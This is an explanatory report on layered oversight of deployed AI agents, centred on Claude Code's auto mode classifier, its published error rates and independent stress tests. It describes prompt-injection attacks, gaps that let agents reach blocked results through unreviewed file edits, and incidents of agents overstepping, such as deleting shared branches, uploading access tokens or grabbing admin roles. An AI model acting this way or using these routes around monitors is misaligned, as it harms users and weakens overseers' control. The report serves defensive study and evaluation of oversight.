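# Combining automated, AI-based and human oversight of deployed AI agents

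## The three kinds of risk and the three layers of oversight

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works on a task over many steps by making tool calls. A tool call is a request to other software, for example to run a command, look up a record, send a message or spend money. Mistakes are more serious in an agent than in a chatbot. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reader can usually check and correct a false statement, whereas an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. Companies therefore monitor the agents they deploy using fixed software rules, other AI models and people. Most of the practical difficulty is in deciding which of these should check what, and when.

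### Where the failure starts

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, August 2026) describes a sample agent that settles refunds for an online shop. Saboo and Dong are Google employees, and the sample showcases Google's own tools. The agent reads a customer's return request, writes a short script to calculate the restocking deduction, enters the refund in a ledger and sends a confirmation.

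Suppose the shop's database still shows the price before a discount. The agent follows every step correctly but refunds too much. Or suppose the customer's receipt has an instruction in tiny print for any software reading it to approve the full amount. The agent has to read the receipt to do its work, and it may obey the instruction. Both are data-related risks, in which the harm starts with a data leak, a wrong or stale record, or hostile instructions in content.

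Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes an attack staged by Google in which a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000 and run code that would expose the shop's secret keys. This is a user-driven risk because the harm starts with a person who gives the agent instructions. A manager can create the same kind of risk without meaning any harm, for example by giving the agent a vague instruction like "clear the complaints by tonight" and overly broad permissions, such as access to the whole payments account.

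Technical risks start in the model or its software, and can arise even when the data are right and the request is reasonable. For example, the payment service might stall after sending a refund, so the agent tries again and the customer is refunded twice. Or the agent might also close the customer's account, having concluded that someone who returns goods no longer needs it. Closing the account is an overeager action, meaning one that is meant to serve the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised.

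The line on the receipt is a prompt injection, an instruction that someone plants in content the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. That content sets off the harm, though one could argue for classing the case as misuse, because an attacker wrote the instruction, or as a technical fault, because the model followed it. In the typical case, however, the attacker has no account with the operator and gives the agent no direct orders, reaching it only through a web page, an email or a file. Syed and colleagues trace the problem to a basic weakness of current language models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, but that weakness is present in every run, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) likewise describes prompt injection as malicious instructions hidden in data.

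Some writers also use "prompt injection" for hostile instructions that the user types into the chat. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calls this "direct" prompt injection and classifies it under user input. It classifies "indirect" prompt injection, where the instructions are planted in web pages or documents, under what the agent observes in its environment, along with outdated and misleading information. This second category matches the data-related type.

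One incident can belong to two types, because harm often needs more than one failure. If the customer doctored the receipt himself, the attack came from a user but reached the agent through data. Díaz and colleagues give an example with no attacker, in which someone asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update" and the agent sends confidential material to the wrong Mike. Both the vague request and the agent's bad guess contributed to the harm. *AgentDoG* deals with such overlaps by recording three things separately for each incident: where the risk came from, what the agent then did wrong, and what harm followed. Older lists treat "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access" as alternatives, although the first can cause the second. For most purposes, it is enough to name both types where both contributed.

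*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to predict where an agent's run is heading, also divides risks by origin into user, environment and agent. Its environment category covers instructions planted in files, emails and tool outputs, so prompt injection falls in the corresponding category. The main difference is that *JANUS* counts only harmful aims as user-originated, such as fraud or harassment, often disguised as ordinary business. When a well-meaning user gives an ambiguous order and the agent acts on a wrong guess, *JANUS* attributes the failure to the agent, under headings such as "missing clarification" and "scope expansion".

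That makes sense because they were sorting training examples by where harmfulness first appears, and an ambiguous order is not harmful in itself. But an operator trying to prevent the next incident has reason to count the order too, since a clearer request or a narrower permission would have left the model less to guess. Wrong and stale records also fit awkwardly in their scheme. The environment category is about hostile content, so an agent that trusts an old price would probably count as having made an incorrect assumption.

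### What belongs to each layer

The automated layer consists of fixed software checks that always return the same result for the same input: permissions, spending limits, allowlists (lists of the addresses or commands an agent may use) and sandboxes (closed environments where code can run without affecting anything outside). A rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order stops the $10,000 payment, whatever the customer wrote and whatever the model concluded. Syed and colleagues see the main strength of such constraints as their independence from the model's reasoning. But they are inflexible, and somebody has to think of every dangerous action in advance. The refund rule, for example, does not stop a $149 payment for goods that were never returned.

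The AI-based layer consists of trained models, from small classifiers to full reviewer agents, that judge what an agent reads, plans or does. A model can compare the refund with the conversation that led to it and detect that the customer never claimed to have returned anything. The model can also be wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool it with the same kind of text that fooled the agent. Díaz and colleagues, who write for a company that sells agents, argue for combining the automated and AI-based layers because classical restrictions don't take context into account and can severely limit a versatile agent, while current language models are still too easy to manipulate to be the only safeguard.

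The human layer consists of the people who approve actions, review alerts, audit samples or stop the agent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring the system and intervening in it. To intervene, the overseer must understand when to act and have the power to do so, so an off switch alone is not enough. Descriptions of real arrangements often omit these requirements. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that the literature tends to mention human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

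Some tools sit near the border between automated and AI-based. A small trained classifier that scores messages for signs of fraud belongs to the AI-based layer because it learned its rule from examples, even though, like ordinary software, it is fast and cheap to run and may return the same score every time for the same message. Nobody can tell in advance which messages it will get wrong, so its reliability has to be estimated from a sample. A sandbox belongs to the automated layer even when a language model wrote the code inside it, since the sandbox's restrictions do not depend on any judgement about the code. The "Semantic Gateway" in Google's refund sample is also automated, despite its name, because Help Net Security describes it as applying deterministic checks that match known attack patterns and card numbers and enforce transaction limits.

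A rule in the agent's own instructions never to refund more than the order's value is not part of any oversight layer. It works only if the supervised model follows it, and prompt injection can get around it.

### Where a check can sit

Input checks run before the model reads anything. An allowlist can confine the agent to trusted websites, and a classifier can scan an incoming receipt for planted instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, treats such checks as the first line of defence but notes that some attacks look harmless in the prompt and become visible only in the action that follows.

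A check made before an action can examine a particular tool call, with an amount and a recipient, which is much more definite. In a simple design from *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), software intercepts each proposed call and applies fixed rules. These let the call pass, block it, or return an explanation, such as that the customer number is missing, so that the agent can correct itself. After a set number of failed attempts, the software blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history. Handing a case from one layer to a slower or more expensive one is called escalation.

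Other checks operate while the agent is running. Google's sample runs the agent's scripts in a sandbox without network access and stops any script after five seconds. An AI monitor can follow the whole sequence of steps, which matters when each step looks fine by itself. Xiong and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets up graphics software and later, for an unrelated job, plans to install a newer driver. The update looks routine by itself but would break the earlier installation.

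Logs and audits provide oversight after the run. The refund sample attaches a cryptographic signature to each database entry, and a background audit raises an alert if someone later changes $149 to $10,000. The alert is good evidence of tampering, but a valid signature does not show that the original refund was correct, because an agent deceived by a customer will sign a bad payment too. Reviewers can also look for patterns that no single case reveals. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. Systemic oversight comes too late for the current customer but may help later ones.

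### Approving actions and supervising from outside

People can occupy these positions in two ways. With a human in the loop, the agent stops until someone approves the action. With a human on the loop, the agent carries on by default while someone watches and can interrupt it. Debates about autonomous weapons use the same distinction, where a person in the loop must initiate the weapon's action and a person on the loop may abort it.

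The phrase "human in the loop" often covers more than approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, identify three traditions behind it. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in weapons policy the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback that developers can use for training. AI agents combine all three roles, and the person who requested the task often has to fill them. For example, the shop employee who asked for the refund must also judge whether each step towards it is safe.

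Approval gives a person the chance to prevent harm but interrupts them each time. Frequent interruptions lead to approval fatigue, a decline in attention when most requests are harmless. Supervision from outside takes less attention per action but can prevent harm only if there is time to intervene. A supervisor who reads a daily list of the shop's payments can still cancel a bad one if payments take two days to clear, but can only record the loss if they clear instantly. Díaz and colleagues accordingly reserve explicit confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, such as large payments, mass deletions and changes to security settings. This seems right, though some rule or model must still make the difficult decision about which actions are critical.

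### Misses and false alarms

Any check that sorts actions into dangerous and harmless can make two kinds of error. The miss rate (the false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The false-alarm rate (the false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 20 of them dangerous and 980 harmless. A classifier gives each refund a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the shop flags everything above 80. This catches 15 of the dangerous refunds and flags 49 of the harmless ones. The miss rate is 25% (5 of 20), and the false-alarm rate is 5% (49 of 980).

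The shop then lowers the cut-off to 60. The classifier catches 18 of the 20, so the miss rate falls to 10%, but it also flags 196 harmless refunds, a false-alarm rate of 20%. The scores overlap because some honest customers write strange messages and some fraudsters write ordinary ones, so any cut-off low enough to catch careful fraudsters also flags odd but honest customers. Moving the cut-off lowers one rate but raises the other, though a better classifier could lower both.

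Harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate creates a lot of review work. At the lower cut-off, the shop must review 214 flagged refunds, of which only 18, about one in twelve, are dangerous.

Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. It avoids three misses but adds 147 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if one miss is worse than 49 false alarms. Chaturvedi and colleagues make the same point about software that detects unsupported claims in a model's answers. In their example, a reference text supports three of an answer's four claims, so the answer scores 0.75. It goes to review because the cut-off is 0.85, but it would have passed with a cut-off of 0.70. They consider choosing the cut-off as much a decision about accountability as a technical one, and want the operator to record the reasons for it.

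Xiong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in laboratory tests of their guard model. With a balanced training setting, attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time on average across three sets of tests, and the agent completed 68% of a separate set of harmless tasks, the same share as with no guard. Changing one training weight cut attack success to 3.4%, but completion of the harmless tasks fell to 46.4%. The three other settings they tried were worse than the balanced one on both measures. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Attack success is also only a rough stand-in for the miss rate, since an attack can fail for reasons other than the guard catching it.

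Operators can reduce the trade-off with a cascade, in which a cheap check runs on every action and an expensive one runs only on the actions the cheap check flags. The shop could keep the lower cut-off and pay for careful review of 214 refunds instead of 1,000. The reviewer would clear most of the false alarms but would never see the two dangerous refunds that scored below 60. He would also miss some of the other 18, and he would miss more if the two checks tend to fail on the same cases, which is called having correlated misses.

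## Claude Code's auto mode, where an AI classifier replaces routine approvals

Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, uses a cascade of this kind. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. Users approved almost all of these requests, and some switched them off. A sandbox was safer, but developers had to configure it for each new capability, and anything that needed the network broke the isolation. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions in the user's place, and the rest go ahead without a prompt.

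Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, for example by using a password it happened to find. It may misjudge what an action will affect, for example by deleting a shared resource it took for a test copy. An attacker may redirect it by prompt injection. Finally, the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice.

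Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of them. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In this report's terms, overeagerness, honest mistakes and misalignment are technical risks, while prompt injection is a data-related risk. The list does not include users who want to do harm, which fits the design, since auto mode mostly judges the agent by what the user wanted.

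### The path of a tool call

Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", a request Anthropic adapted from its incident log. A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and a shared server may also hold colleagues' branches. The agent lists the branches, updates a file in the project folder, and then issues a command to delete every branch on the server whose name matches a pattern.

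Claude Code first checks each of these calls against fixed rules, starting with the user's own, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the call through, with some exceptions. Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one covering every Python command, because the most dangerous commands could otherwise skip review. Narrower allow rules stay in force and carry a smaller risk. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a rule for one harmless command can also let through a destructive option that the rule's author did not foresee. Users can avoid this by sending every command to the classifier, but then they wait for a decision each time.

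If no user rule decides whether an action is allowed, Claude Code allows read-only actions, such as listing the branches. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, except in some protected locations. Anthropic reasons that reviewing every edit would slow down routine coding, and that developers can inspect edits later through version control, the software that records each change to a project.

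The deletion goes to the classifier, as do web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The first stage is a fast filter that gives a single yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The command runs unless the filter flags it, in which case the model examines the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. The two stages differ only in their final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the processing from the first.

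In this case the classifier should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive, and the developer may have meant only the branches on his own machine. The agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block.

A separate probe screens what tools return, such as web pages, file contents and command output. When something looks like a planted instruction, the probe adds a warning telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request, but it does not block anything. To succeed, an injection has to divert the agent despite the probe and then produce an action that the classifier, which never sees the injected text, classifies as safe and wanted. Because the two checks use different evidence, they should miss the same attacks less often than two checks reading the same text would,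 although Anthropic's article does not measure how often both fail on the same attack.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent about to do something dangerous can also produce a plausible justification, for example that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes tool results, because hostile instructions arrive in them. If a file tells the agent to send the project's secret keys to a web address "for validation" and the agent obeys, the classifier sees only that the agent is sending keys to an outside address without a request from the user, which is enough to block the action.

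Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier perform worse on a set of overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The main drawback is that the classifier lacks facts the agent has. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. It may also be unable to tell whose job it is. Nor does it see the output of a command that would show whether a repository is public.

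Anthropic has since begun to supply some of these facts through ordinary software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check on whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. This seems a good compromise, since the classifier gets the relevant fact without reading a web page or the agent's account of it.

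The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that can come with a project. Teams can use it to forbid an action for everyone, but a stranger's repository may also contain one, so the classifier seems slightly open to influence from text the user did not write.

### Block rules and the user's consent

The March version had more than twenty default block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security (for example by turning off logging), trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Anthropic's current list is longer and includes merging code that no human has approved, disabling tests that guard security, and starting another agent without human approval or a sandbox.

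The rules are in ordinary English, and the classifier applies them in a fixed order. A hard denial applies whatever the user says. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an unauthorised destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Soft denials cover destructive actions that may be legitimate, and a listed exception or the user's explicit request can lift them.

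The user's request has to be specific. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Even "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user names the branch. An approval normally covers only one action, not later ones.

A hard denial takes precedence over other rules, but it works only if the classifier recognises that a command would leak data. The deny rules that run before the classifier do not depend on it, but they match a command as written and may miss another command with the same effect. A company that wants strong protection against a particular action therefore has reason to use both.

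Limits that a user states in conversation are weaker. If a developer writes "don't push until I review", the classifier blocks pushes, but it rereads that condition from the conversation each time. The condition can therefore disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier blocked inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
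- In a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- An employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

All three appear to be overeager actions or honest mistakes, which Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch. Anthropic selected these successes as examples, so they do not indicate how often the classifier works.

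### Subagents and the return to a person

An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, which works separately and reports back. In the subagent's conversation, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in the instruction looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It then reviews the subagent's actions under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier checks its work again in case a prompt injection diverted the subagent. If this check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

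If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Only blocks count towards these limits, so dangerous actions that the classifier allows never trigger a pause.

In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. The March design ended the run at this point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action. This is convenient when the blocks are false alarms, but a misdirected agent can keep trying variations of the blocked action, and each one is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake.

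People can also choose to leave auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) covers three companies that use it. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every call by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, returns to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are customer stories on Anthropic's own website, so they may not be typical, but the practices they describe are consistent with Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally.

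### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic published results in March for the first stage alone and for the two stages together.

| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

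On the real tool calls, the first stage flagged about 850 harmless actions, and the second cleared about 810 of them. The second stage reviews only actions the first has flagged, so adding it can only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate. In the synthetic set, the second stage let through 39 leaks that the first had caught.

The tradeoff was probably necessary for a tool meant to work without interruptions. With the first stage alone, about one in every twelve calls would trigger a false alarm. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 calls would have two on average. Most of these disrupt the work only slightly, because the agent can usually find another way to continue.

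A low false-alarm rate per call can still produce denials in many sessions. At a rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one denial, if errors are independent. Vorwerck reports that roughly 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure alone does not show how many of the denials were justified.

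The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. It corresponds to about 9 misses out of 52, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first-stage rate of 6.6% would be 3.4 misses. Anthropic does not explain the fraction, which may come from averaging several runs. The rise from 6.6% to 17% is therefore a difference of only five or six actions. The interval for the 1,000 synthetic leaks is narrower, about 4% to 7%, but these may differ from real leaks.

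The interval does not account for how Anthropic chose the 52 actions. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to compare inputs for the classifier, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new cases.

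In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier might treat this as permission to force-push. It might also treat a user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

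This kind of error is difficult to remove because people rarely spell out everything they are authorising. A classifier that required explicit permission for each step would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove. Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully check every action. Its later study of 1,053 paid testers suggests that few users check that carefully.

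### Later tests for Anthropic

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a combined set of attacks it had seen and attacks Apollo had held back. On the held-back attacks alone, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic worked from. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were deliberately hard and that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

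Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The zero success rate is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one. The 720 attempts were also repeats of 72 scenarios. If repeats of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, the result is compatible with success in up to about 4%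 of similar scenarios. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, so the test left out the protections in the companies' browser products.

Willison (2026), who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents that year, asked on his weblog for more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August the researcher Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are enough to show that the attack can work, but too few to estimate its general success rate.

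### The independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues reported a miss rate of 81%, far above Anthropic's 17%. They wrote 128 requests covering four kinds of operations work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting branches. The user's aim was always clear, but the request could leave open exactly what the agent should change. The requests varied in how specific they were, how much the action could affect, and whether the targets were test or production systems.

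For each request, the researchers listed what the agent was authorised to change and what it had to leave alone. In one case, it could cancel a particular job but had to leave alone another whose name differed by a single letter. An AI model then compared these lists with 253 changes that the agent attempted. In a sample of 50, the model's judgement differed from a human's in six cases. Reversing all six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

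The published percentages imply that 142 of the 253 actions went beyond what the user had authorised, and that auto mode let 115 of those 142 through.

| | Project edits, which skip the classifier | Actions the classifier reviewed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All actions | 93 | 160 | 253 |
| Unauthorised actions | 51 | 91 | 142 |
| Unauthorised actions let through | 51 | 64 | 115 |
| Miss rate | 100% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

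The unreviewed edits make up 44% of the misses, but excluding them lowers the miss rate only from 81% to 70%. That closes 11 percentage points of the 64-point gap between this study's result and Anthropic's. The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it reviewed, a false-alarm rate of 31.9%.

The edits were common partly because the test recorded the state of its simulated systems in files in the project folder. When an agent could not find the expected command, it often edited these files directly and achieved the same result. The miss rate for deleting stored files was 92.9%. In many real projects, editing a local file would not cancel a job on a remote cluster, but some teams define their servers or data pipelines in project files, so the gap affects them. Anthropic's current rules still allow most project edits, although the classifier now checks for some dangerous changes,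 such as ones that would leak secrets, when the agent commits or uploads them.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic used 52 actions that a person or a later review had noticed, while Ji and colleagues counted every action outside the authorised list, including small ones on test systems. Their tasks also often depended on who owned a job or branch, information the classifier may lack because it does not receive tool results. The researchers found that it rarely flagged the deletion of one specific branch belonging to a colleague but flagged the deletion of several at once more often. They suggest that it was responding to the size of the operation without checking whether the user had authorised each target, though differences between the tasks may explain part of the pattern.

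On production systems, the classifier blocked 34.8% of authorised actions, compared with 9.2% on test systems, and still missed 74.7% of unauthorised ones. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of refusing them. This makes sense when ownership is unclear, since the user may know at once whose job it is.

Ji and colleagues think their result is compatible with Anthropic's because the two studies used such different tasks. They tested one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran each request once, and studied the April version of a classifier that Anthropic has since changed. Their 81% miss rate should not be applied to everyday coding, but for an agent that manages shared systems on vague instructions, it is probably a better indication of the risk than Anthropic's 17%.

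### Where auto mode is the default

Auto mode began as an optional research preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic started making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in.

From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Manual mode is the default for unattended runs and for sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Users can select another default, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

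On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators will receive an email before the change reaches their organisations. Anthropic says it used its test findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but it published results only for Claude Code. Those results do not show how often the classifier makes mistakes in the other apps, where the work may be quite different from coding.

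## How well people catch dangerous agent actions

Auto mode replaces the user's judgement with a classifier's, so its value depends on how well users judge. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that compared the two directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

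The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked it in 937 of the same cases, or 89%, including 137 of the 143 that testers refused and 800 that they did not. With this many testers, the margin of error for their refusal rate is about plus or minus two percentage points.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. In its article, Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous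 commands even early in a session.

### What the testers had at stake

The testers were not working on their own code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer has more reason to stop and read a command that would delete her own company's data, and she may understand the command better than a hired tester would. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real ones are ambiguous. Developers at work probably catch more than 13.6% of commands this obvious, but the study does not show how much more.

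The testers also only approved or refused single commands, so the result provides little evidence of how well people review a plan, read finished code or notice that an agent has drifted from its task. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in this study, and a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4% in March suggests that it did not reach 89% by refusing commands indiscriminately, though Anthropic measured that rate on an earlier version and on different commands.

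Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, as it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The article does not list the commands, which may resemble the dangers that the classifier's rules describe. Ji and colleagues used vaguer requests and counted smaller oversteps, and they found that the classifier missed most of the unauthorised actions. The 89% is therefore probably its score on easy cases. But the testers faced the same cases, and the choice of commands alone cannot explain a gap of 75 percentage points between them and the classifier.

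### Two independent experiments

People did much better in a preregistered experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

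Several differences from Anthropic's test could explain the higher figure. Yan described each action in a plain sentence that gave the recipient, the data or the amount, whereas a coding agent often shows a line of code. There were only 18 prompts, and participants should have refused more than a third of them. Participants had also just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do, which may have made them more cautious.

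Approvals varied across the seven actions. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. They seem to have decided more by whether they minded the action than by whether they had asked for it. That is a sensible way to use an assistant, so counting every approval as a miss would be harsh.

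For a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions on its own and sent participants the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts. This slightly weakens the case that people will look harder if a filter sends them only the suspicious actions, although the task was so short that fatigue had little time to build up.

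A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the unrequested actions came to them for a decision, they approved 133 of 199. After statistical adjustment, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action. Yan recruited some of the group later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The rules themselves did little harm, since they let only 15 unrequested actions run automatically. People who had written rules may have assumed that any action that reached them was acceptable, but the experiment did not test this.

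Results are much worse when nothing prompts the user to decide. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job application led a hiring agent to favour the applicant. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident they could recognise AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that the experts trusted the agent's process and paid too little attention to the content.

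These participants were badly placed to catch a prompt injection because they saw the agent's polished result, while the evidence of tampering was in a document they had asked the agent to read for them.

### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, because if 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of all requests.

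Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast with other approval requests as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible, but people also reject plans for ordinary reasons, such as preferring a different design, so the rate does not show that they detect dangerous steps. When reviewing a plan, users do at least know what they want done.

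Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. About 62% had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. Many users therefore had no human review for auto mode to replace.

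Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even an attentive user can't see from the prompt.

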